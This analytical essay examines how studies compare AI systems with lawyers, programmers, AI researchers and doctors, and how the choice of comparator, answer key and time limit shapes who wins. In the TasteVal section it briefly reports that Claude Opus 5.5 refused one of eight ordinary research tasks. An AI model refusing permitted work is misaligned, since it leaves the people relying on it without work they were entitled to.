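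Stanford Law School's headline, *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, goes further than the paper's title. The researchers asked the judges to consider clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness to a student and then go with their overall judgement, rather than mark answers right or wrong. Sarath Sanga, a co-author at Yale, defends this on the Stanford page by pointing out that legal questions often have no single right answer. But the professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. The researchers could also have had those 24 marked for correctness, which would have been the more informative test.

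Judges could flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, which is the closest the study comes to measuring error. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers and 12% of professors' answers. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so a few professors account for much of the difference.

### Practising lawyers with time and tools

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, gave practising lawyers much better conditions in *VLAIR* (2025), its test of legal research. Lawyers from one US firm, all experienced in research for clients, had two weeks to answer about 200 questions. They could use any resource except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered the same questions in July 2025.

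The lawyers scored 69% and the AI products between 74% and 78%. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, citing the right legal authorities 40%, and presentation 10%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71%, according to a Business Wire release from Alexi, one of the specialist vendors, while the AI products averaged about 80%. So AI still led when the humans had two weeks and could do research, rather than three minutes and no research, although the tasks and the people were different too.

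The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question. One question was what California law provides if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers understood that it was about selling securities and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions.

Vals AI also reports that the AI products led on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they were ahead. Those margins would imply an overall AI lead of about 21 points, roughly three times the actual one, so they must have some other basis or contain an error. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication, and a vendor with a poor score has more reason to do so. The lawyers' result is a single group figure meant to represent the average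 lawyer, so it can't be used to compare the AI with the best lawyers.

An earlier Vals report covered more kinds of work. According to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025), four legal AI tools matched or beat a lawyer control group on many of the report's seven tasks, which were drawn from large US law firms.

LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports the best individual lawyer's score as well as the average. The group LegalBenchmarks.ai set 30 drafting tasks and measured how often first drafts were reliable. The lawyers averaged 56.7%, the best lawyer reached 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 AI tools, reached 73.3%. Gemini's score equals 22 reliable drafts out of 30, five more than the lawyers' average. If the best lawyer attempted all 30 tasks, that lawyer produced 21 reliable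 drafts, one fewer than Gemini.

News coverage confused the best lawyer's score with the score of lawyers in general. Decoder.ca's *Study Finds AI Surpasses Lawyers in Contract Drafting* (2025) gives the score to beat as "70% for lawyers", but that was the best lawyer's score. In this case the error made the AI look less impressive than it was. The same report puts the lawyers' average time at 12 minutes a draft, closer to the professors' three minutes than to the researchers' two weeks.

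Contract review has the most junior comparators. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with junior lawyers and with outsourcing firms that review contracts. The researchers, who worked at the legal software company Onit, concluded that the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy in deciding whether a contract raised a legal issue. GPT-4 and the outsourcers both scored 0.87 on that task, according to *Legal Tech AI Matches LPO Accuracy on Contract Review* (Blake, 2026). This is an F-score, which combines the share of real issues that a reviewer finds with the share of the reviewer's findings that are real. GPT-4 did worse at locating the issues in the text.

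A more recent contract-review study used a more senior comparator. BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026) reports that Ivo, a specialist legal product, performed almost identically to "an experienced human attorney". If the study used only one attorney, choosing a different one could easily have changed the result.

None of this evidence compares the newest models with lawyers. The leading ones score about 88.5% on Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated in October 2026, but it compares AI models only with one another. The models are probably further ahead of the average lawyer by now, but nobody has measured the gap.

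### How an answer key limits the score

In the contract-review study by Martin and colleagues, senior lawyers decided what the correct answers were. This is a sensible way to mark junior lawyers, but a system that is better than the senior lawyers could be marked wrong for correct answers that differ from theirs.

Suppose a panel of senior lawyers decides whether each of 100 contract clauses is acceptable and gets 90 right. The testers use the panel's decisions as the answer key. An AI that gets all 100 right disagrees with the panel on ten, so it scores 90. A junior lawyer trained by the panel repeats its ten mistakes and adds five of her own. She gets only 85 right, but she scores 95, five points more than the AI, because she disagrees with the panel on only five clauses.

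A perfect score on this test means complete agreement with the panel, so no score can show that anyone is better than the panel. The AI can still beat junior lawyers if they make enough mistakes that the panel avoided. A different test is needed to show that it beats senior lawyers. The same limit applies in medicine when physicians write the scoring rubric.

Scores below the maximum are also hard to interpret. GPT-4's 0.87 on contract review may count against it some issues where it was right and the senior lawyers were wrong, and the only way to find out is to review the disagreements. Errors in the answer key matter more as systems improve. If the panel got 10 of 100 clauses wrong, those ten entries add a little noise to the score of an AI that makes 30 mistakes on the other 90, but they account for most of the marks lost by an AI that makes only two.

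One remedy is to send every disagreement to new experts without telling them which answer came from the key. Vals AI did part of this. Law firms supplied the reference answers, and at least two evaluators marked each response without knowing who had written it. The evaluators could depart from a reference answer that was incomplete or had minor errors. But the firms supplied these answers partly to spare the evaluators from researching the law themselves, so a serious mistake could go unnoticed. A response also needed the reference answer's citations to get full marks for legal authority, so it could lose marks for relying on a different but equally good case.

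One question in the study pointed to the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. The lawyers and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the correct law, and Vals AI dropped the question. If the mistake had been in the reference answer, an evaluator who trusted it would have marked down their correct answers.

Answer keys can also penalise a professional style. The lawyers got fewer zeros than the AI products but more partial credit, which Vals AI attributes to their shorter, more direct answers. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave the statutory definition and one court ruling, without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products explained the exceptions at length and scored between 80% and 100%. The lawyers deserved to lose some marks, because a nonprofit's managers would want to know about those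 exceptions. In practice, though, a client can ask follow-up questions, which the test didn't allow.

### What blind preference rewards

The blind preference judgments that Salinas and colleagues used remove this limit because there is no answer key to agree with. A professor can recognise that an answer is better than any she would have written, but she can only reward what she notices. If the AI is right about a point that most professors misunderstand, they may well prefer a colleague's answer that makes the same mistake they would.

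Judges can also prefer a well-written answer to one that is better on the law. In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds on average once the judge had settled in. Most people need about that long just to read two 90-word answers, and 90 words was the approximate target length for the AI answers. Judges saw all the pairs for one question together, so they would often have been rereading an answer, but even so they had little time to check a case or a statute.

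Longer answers were more likely to win, and length was the strongest predictor among the seven text features the researchers measured. They had tried to control for length by telling the AI systems to write between 50 and 108 words, or up to 155 if the question needed it. The range of 50 to 108 words covered the middle half of the professors' sample answers, so about a quarter of the samples were shorter than the AI's minimum.

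The AI systems won more often than length and the other features predicted, and the researchers conclude that content explains at least part of the advantage. That is plausible, but the features were surface measures, such as reading ease and the number of question marks, which don't measure whether a persuasive explanation is correct. Judges also agreed with one another more than a general preference for AI answers would explain. The researchers interpret this as a shared professional standard, but a shared taste for full, smooth explanations would produce the same agreement.

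Their best reply to this worry is a comparison among the judges. If the AI answers had been polished but flawed, the professors who wrote the best answers should have been more likely to reject them than the other judges were. They weren't, although sixteen judges are too few to rule out a modest difference.

Winning a comparison doesn't make an answer good, either. An essay worth 30 out of 100 wins a blind comparison against one worth 20. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that when experts marked AI answers to the written part of the exam on an absolute scale, the average was 25.6 out of 100. About one answer in seven was adequate or better. The models included o3 and Claude 3 Opus, which are far behind today's, so the score is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

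Blinding can also fail. Graders of Indian law exams for *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) didn't know which scripts came from AI, but the style often made them suspicious. At Stanford, the researchers kept words of encouragement in the answers because many professors had used them too, and warned the judges not to treat such words as a sign of AI.

Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to rank newer models without another round of judging by professors. They first checked that it agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. The judge ranked every AI system above the professors, with Claude Opus 4.7 first. A judge chosen for agreeing with the professors will tend to favor fluent answers if they do.

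AI judges can also make marking errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave much higher marks than the human examining committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one might do better, but a tester would have to check its marks against those of human examiners for each kind of task.

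### The verdict under each comparator

Two sources differ on how people working with AI compare with AI alone. On a set of German legal problems in *BenGER* (2026), people scored higher when they worked with AI, but an AI judge still placed them in the middle of the range of AI models. Harvey, which sells legal AI, reports in its *Contract Intelligence Benchmark* that lawyers using its review tool routinely beat both lawyers alone and the AI alone by 5% or more.

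None of these tests scored the combined answer of several lawyers. When testers get senior lawyers to agree on an answer, they use it as the answer key, so law's strongest human comparator isn't scored. An empty cell in the table means that these tests didn't measure that comparison.

| Test | Typical expert (median or average) | Best individual | Aggregated crowd | Assisted expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
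| Bar exam, against people who passed (Martínez) | GPT-4 slightly behind | GPT-4 behind | | |
| Students' contract-law questions (Salinas and colleagues) | AI ahead | About level | | |
| Legal research (Vals AI) | AI ahead | | | |
| Contract drafting (LawNext) | Best AI ahead | Best AI narrowly ahead | | |
| Contract review (Blake; Harvey) | GPT-4 level with outsourcers | | | Assisted lawyers ahead of AI alone |
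| German legal problems (*BenGER*) | Best AI ahead | | | Best AI ahead |

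## Coding and AI research: how the time allowed changes the winner

The legal tests can't isolate the effect of time, because tests with different time limits also use different tasks. This is easier in coding, where a program can often score unfinished work within minutes. Testers can then record how good each side's solution is after one hour, two hours and so on.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose an engineer and an AI each try to speed up the same program, and testers score the results from 0 to 100. After t hours, the AI's score is 60(1 − e^(−t)) and the engineer's is 90(1 − e^(−t/8)). The AI's score levels off near 60 within a few hours, while the engineer's levels off near 90 after several days of work.

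| Time allowed | AI's score | Engineer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 52 | 20 |
| 8 hours | 60 | 57 |
| 16 hours | 60 | 78 |
| 32 hours | 60 | 88 |

The curves cross when the engineer's score reaches 60, at t = 8 ln 3, or about 8.8 hours. A tester who allows one eight-hour day will report that the AI is slightly better, but with two days the engineer wins by 18 points.

Curves like these are plausible because an AI writes code quickly and already knows the standard techniques, while an engineer may spend the first few hours working out how the program fits together. She overtakes the AI if she keeps learning from failed attempts and it doesn't.

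In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The agents led when both sides had little time, and the experts led when both had a lot. Either result could have been reported alone, but the change in the lead is more useful to know.

Newer models keep improving for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on AI research tasks with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution and resorted to adjusting its settings. 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. In the invented example, if the AI's ceiling rose from 60 to 80, the engineer would catch up after 17.6 hours instead of 8.8, and with a ceiling of 90 or more, the engineer would never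 catch up.

### Equal time, equal cost and equal computing power

Giving both sides the same number of hours makes sense for urgent work, such as repairing a website that has gone down, but it favours whoever works faster. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

An employer with no deadline may care more about cost. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's attempt cost $9,123, counting the expert's time at $119 an hour. For the cost of one expert attempt, a tester could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best attempt, while $282 would pay for only a little over two hours of an expert's time, before any computing costs. Extra spending helps only if it improves the AI's work. The AI in the invented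 example would still score 60 after 160 hours, however cheap its hours were.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose a third rule, which gave both sides the same computing power for their experiments. Each side had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, to use within 120 hours of elapsed time. This suits AI research, where experiments can take hours to run and chips are expensive. A researcher who gets the same result from half the chip time is worth as much to a laboratory as a second chip.

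The 40 hours don't include the computing power the AI uses to think, so an AI can save chip time by thinking more. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) between experiments, unless the running experiment finished first, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. The margin of error for the efficiency gain included no improvement. Even so, an AI that looks better at equal computing power may owe some of its lead to uncounted spending on thinking.

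### How human working time becomes a scale

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a task's difficulty as the time people take to do it. METR pays skilled people to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people finish a task in two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, the square root of 2 × 8. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

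METR then runs each AI six times on each task and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. For a task that takes people t hours, a curve of this kind has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how steeply the AI's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon. With h at eight hours and b at 1, the AI would have an 80% chance on a two-hour task, and its 80% time horizon would be two hours.

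The horizon measures how long tasks take people, so an AI with a horizon of eight hours may finish an eight-hour task in one. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

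A horizon also doesn't show whether the AI beats the people who set the scale, because METR sets it using only their successful attempts. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be ahead of these people if they completed only half of the eight-hour tasks they tried, since their own 50% horizon would be eight hours. It would be behind them if they completed nearly all the 12-hour tasks. METR has to compare their results on the same tasks to settle which is better.

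### Whose hours the scale counts

The people METR hires are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They come to each task as outsiders, and METR compares them with a new hire or a freelance contractor. It thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need for similar work in a familiar job.

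A project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, can skip much of the work of finding their way around it. In the formula, the AI's chance of success depends only on the ratio t/h, so dividing every human time by five also divides every horizon by five. If maintainers needed a fifth of the contractors' time, an AI with a horizon of 27 contractor hours would have a horizon of 5.4 maintainer hours, although its performance on every task would be the same. The horizon would also double just as often, provided maintainers saved the same share of time on short and long tasks. They may well not, since knowing a project's history probably saves a larger share of the time on a week's work than on a ten-minute fix.

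Differences among the contractors matter too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that an error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people fail. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes the trend more trustworthy than any particular horizon, although the trend could also change if METR's stronger contractors worked on its harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

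The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need goes from two minutes to 30. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

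### Horizons of up to 27 hours

Long tasks are the hardest to add to the scale because timing each one takes days of a skilled person's work. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which was still too few for the models that followed. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times for the longest tasks are more often guessed than measured. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

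In November 2026 METR published results on new, harder tasks whose answers can be checked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a skilled outsider. The models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. This second result is better evidence about AI and experts because it compares their performance directly. It is also a large change from 2024, when extra time was enough to put the human experts ahead.

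The models did worse where success depends on judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. METR's own researchers judged the designs and know exactly what they need from a new test, so the models faced a more demanding standard than an outside contractor's work.

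In a harsher critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. Some of the gap may reflect who was timed, since employees who know the code would finish a given task sooner than outsiders, but that effect would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 33. Naam's comparison is evidence against extrapolating METR's scale to whole jobs, but not against the direct comparison with METR's contractors on METR's tasks.

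### Twenty-four researchers and a shared coding agent

TasteVal gave its experts unusually good conditions among these tests of AI research. It measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from their results. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they published an example task that isn't used in the test. In that example, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text as accurately as possible.

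In an ordinary coding test, a fast programmer can make up for poor choices by trying more things. To prevent this, Jaffe and Sherburn had the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, write and run all the code. The experts and the AI models described the experiments they wanted, and the agent reported the results. It wasn't told whether the requests came from a person or an AI. Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it did all the research and coding alone as when it worked through the agent, so using the agent doesn't seem to have held the AI back.

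The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert then worked for 67 hours, and none reached the 120-hour limit.

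Jaffe and Sherburn compare two attempts by taking the weaker one's final score and checking how soon the stronger one reached it. If an expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours of chip time and the AI reaches that score after 20, the AI is twice as efficient. They then average the ratios across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so being four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another cancel out.

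Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1, its final result averaged only 1.14. Both figures can be true because progress slows over time. An AI 2.3 times as efficient reaches the expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours, and the other 23 hours may add little. A laboratory short of chips would consider this a big win for the AI, but a customer who sees only the finished product might hardly notice the difference.

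The choice of measure also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

Opus 5.5 would have had much the same lead in a shorter test. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut off all the attempts at various points from 10 hours upwards, its advantage stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. They also found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with more than 40 hours. On these tasks, people no longer overtook AI as the time allowed increased, at least within the range they tested.

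The 2.3 figure is a partly indirect comparison with people. Once an AI has passed the experts' best score, comparing the two shows only how quickly it reached that score, not how much further it went. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5.0, then converted the result into human terms using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes its result.

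The tasks probably favour AI in one respect, because each has a quick and reliable score to aim for. Researchers usually have to work out how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see the method, so the lower figure is unfair to the AI, and four tasks are too few to rule out chance. Still, the drop suggests that clear scoring could account for a good part of the AI's lead.

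The experts were also better at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which was ahead of the expert baseline on estimated efficiency, rarely repeated an experiment to check it. An expert reading its results could have spotted and corrected for this weakness, so its higher score didn't make the AI epistemically efficient relative to the experts.

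### What the best of at least two can show

TasteVal's human baseline on each task was the best expert attempt, while Opus 5.5's result was its average over six attempts. This is a harder test for the AI than comparing averages. But with 24 experts and eight tasks, the best attempt was chosen from only three on average, and sometimes from two.

If n people are a random sample of a profession, the best of them will on average outperform a fraction n/(n + 1) of it. That puts the best of two at the 67th percentile and the best of three at the 75th, with some of that lead due to luck. To put the baseline at the 96th percentile, Jaffe and Sherburn would have needed 24 experts on every task, which at $9,123 an attempt would have cost about $1.75 million instead of roughly $220,000. The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 chooses experiments more efficiently than a good specialist, but it can't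 show that Opus 5.5 is better than the leading researcher in each field, even though the experts' employers were among the most prestigious available.

The confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 accounts for the choice of tasks and for variation between the AI's attempts, but treats the experts' results as fixed. A different group of 24 experts might have set a higher or lower baseline, so the true uncertainty is wider. The lower end is already so close to 1 that a somewhat stronger group could make the AI's lead statistically doubtful. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

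Working in an unfamiliar way may have held the experts back a little. A monitoring program rejected about 5.6 proposed experiments per expert, mostly because the descriptions were too vague, compared with 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 hours of chip time than in the first 10, so they were still learning how to instruct the coding agent. Rejected proposals used no chip time, which limits their effect on the experts' results under TasteVal's rule. If both sides had been limited by elapsed time, the time lost to rejections would have counted against the experts.

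TasteVal's experts already had AI help with the coding, and in ordinary work they could also use it for the rest. The gain would depend on the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study that randomly assigned models, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

### Contests against the world's best

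Programming contests offer a much stronger human comparator. Everyone in a world final has already beaten many strong competitors, has trained for that kind of problem and badly wants to win.

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the same time limit, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. No team solved the problem that the best team missed, so the teams' pooled score, which counts every problem solved by any team, is also 11. Beating the pooled score is a stronger result than beating the best team, although the contestants were students and each team had to share a single computer. The equal time limit didn't equalise computing power or cost.

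People did better in another 2025 final, which the contest organiser AtCoder held in Tokyo. The finalists had ten hours for a single optimisation problem, in which they could keep improving their solutions. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, won and OpenAI's entry came second, so the AI beat the typical finalist but not the best one. The extra time may not explain why people did better than in the five-hour final, because the two contests also had different problems and contestants. Both results predate the much stronger models of 2026.

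### Who wins, by comparator and time limit

On well-defined coding and research tasks, the best AI systems now usually match or beat a skilled professional who is new to the project, even when the work would take that person days. None of these tests compares the newest models with maintainers working on their own code, which is the comparison that matters most to a company thinking of replacing its maintainers.

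| Test | Time allowed | Typical expert | Best individual or team | Aggregated crowd | Assisted expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | Short and long | AI ahead at first, experts ahead later | | | |
| Coding and optimisation tasks, 2026 (Kinniment and colleagues) | Depends on the task | AI usually level or ahead | | | |
| TasteVal, 2026 (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 40 hours of chip time | Opus 5.5 ahead | Opus 5.5 ahead of the best of about three | | |
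| ICPC finals, 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI ahead | OpenAI ahead by one problem | OpenAI ahead by one problem | |
| AtCoder final, 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI ahead | OpenAI behind | | |

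## Medicine: reference works, specialists and teams

Doctors normally look things up, ask colleagues and send difficult patients to specialists, so the result of comparing them with an AI depends on how much of this the testers allow. In 2025, Microsoft compared its diagnostic system with doctors who had no reference works. In 2026 it added a comparison with doctors who had them, and the system's lead shrank although its score hardly changed.

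### A case that starts with two sentences

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, where doctors reason through a difficult real case before hearing the final diagnosis. The person or AI taking the test gets a summary of two or three sentences and has to find out the rest, whereas earlier tests usually gave an AI the whole case at once, often with a list of possible answers.

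At each turn, the test taker can ask about the patient's history or examination, order particular tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the test taker asks for. If the test taker orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test taker was on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies found eight that might be a problem, but none that gave away the diagnosis.

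Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, the model behind the AI's best results, so it could have favoured answers written in its own style. But when Microsoft's doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses, half from the AI and half from people, they disagreed with the Judge on only five. In four of those, they thought it had been too strict.

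Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a single language model play a panel of five doctors who debate the case. For example, one doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another argues against the leading diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

### Twenty-one generalists without reference works

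The comparison group was 21 doctors from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors were right 19.9% of the time on average, and the best reached 41%. MAI-DxO reached 85.5%. Microsoft announced the result in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* and described the system as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians.

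The AI outscored the doctors here whether the comparator is the median or the best individual. Each doctor completed about 36 cases, so if all 21 had been equally skilled, luck alone would have raised the top score to about 33%. The best doctor's 41% therefore probably reflects some real skill, but it is still less than half the AI's score. GPT-4o, an older model working without the simulated panel, also beat it with 49.3%.

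The test conditions matter more. Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. This was reasonable, because the NEJM cases are online and a search could have led straight to the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have made the doctors AI-assisted experts. But the ban took away tools that doctors normally have, and knowing when to look something up is part of their skill. The ban probably hurt their performance more than it would hurt a language model's, because the model has been trained on much of the medical literature.

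The doctors had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. That is about as long as an ordinary appointment, and few people would expect a family doctor to solve an NEJM case in that time. The researchers also asked them to complete as many cases as they could during the study, which may have encouraged them to move on quickly. The doctors didn't learn whether their answers were right, so they couldn't tell whether more time would have helped.

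The two sides also attempted different sets of cases. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent, while the AI's headline figure covers all 304. Scoring both sides on the same 56 cases would have widened the AI's lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. The models are unlikely to have memorised the 56 cases, since the researchers kept them hidden until they finished designing the system, and most appeared after the models' training data ended.

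The claims about cost need more care, because no single version of MAI-DxO was both cheaper than the doctors and as accurate as the best version. The doctors' tests cost $2,963 per case, including a fixed charge for each visit. One version of MAI-DxO got 79.9% of cases right for about $2,400 per case, and the most accurate version got 85.5% right for $7,184. The cheaper version was still four times as accurate as the doctors, so the trade-off hardly weakens the result.

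### What textbooks and the internet changed

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a new version of the study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the complex cases, while doctors scored 22% without reference works and 36% with textbooks and online references. The researchers also added more typical emergency department cases, on which the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

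| Comparison | Doctors | AI | AI's score as a multiple of the doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, no references (2025) | 19.9% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| Complex cases, no references (2026) | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Complex cases, with references (2026) | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 percentage points, a relative increase of nearly two-thirds, and reduced the AI's advantage from almost four times their accuracy to a little over twice. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians using textbooks and the internet. Most of the change from the 2025 claim of four times came from letting the doctors look things up, but a reader who remembered that claim might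 conclude that the AI had got worse or the doctors had got better.

The open-book score of 36% is too high if any of the doctors came across the published case while searching, the risk that led the researchers to bar searching in the first place. That error would make the AI's lead look smaller than it is, so it doesn't threaten the claim that the AI outperformed these doctors.

Nori and colleagues had acknowledged that they didn't know whether the AI's success on the rare and puzzling cases in the 2025 study would carry over to everyday medicine. It largely did on the emergency cases, where the AI's score fell by only three points. The doctors did much better on these than on the NEJM cases, as one would expect of generalists who see common conditions every week.

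Neither version shows how the AI would do with people who have nothing seriously wrong. Every patient in the NEJM set had a disease, usually a serious one, so the set can't measure false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about headaches and five have a rare disease. A system that spots all five but also suspects the disease in 4% of the others would send about 40 people for tests they don't need. A doctor who is slow to suspect rare diseases does badly on NEJM cases but spares many of those 40 people the unnecessary tests.

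### The specialists and teams who weren't there

The doctors in both versions worked alone, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft didn't include specialist teams. The results therefore don't show that the AI is better than specialists or hospital teams, who would normally handle such patients.

The study also didn't allow doctors to refer patients to a specialist, which is the most sensible thing a generalist can do with a baffling case. They could only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. The primary care doctor's job is to form some initial ideas and refer the patient to the right cancer specialist, who then runs the advanced tests. In the study, a doctor who correctly recognised within five minutes that the patient needed a blood specialist would have got no credit.

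The researchers defend the comparison partly by arguing that no single doctor could master the full range of these cases. An AI that combines a generalist's breadth with specialists' depth does something no individual can, which they discuss under the heading of superhuman performance. They then ask whether to compare such an AI with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. If a patient is in a remote clinic with only one doctor, the AI should be compared with an individual doctor. At a large teaching hospital, the right comparator is the team, and a claim of "medical superintelligence" requires beating the team as well.

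If generalists picked the right kind of specialist nine times in ten and every wrongly referred patient went undiagnosed, the specialists would have to solve about 92% of the cases correctly referred to them to match the AI's 83%. That is a demanding standard for cases that NEJM chose because they were difficult. But real hospitals can send a patient to another specialist when the first one can't make a diagnosis.

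A hospital team would also be hard to score on this test because the published diagnosis usually comes from the hospital that treated the patient, often after a biopsy or another decisive test. As in law, the strongest human comparator supplied the answer key. The treating team's record looks perfect only because a case without a firm diagnosis would not make a good teaching conference, and the team may have needed weeks to reach the diagnosis. Something similar applies to the emergency cases. *SDBench*, the benchmark's own page, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, says these cases came from hospital records and resemble discharge summaries.

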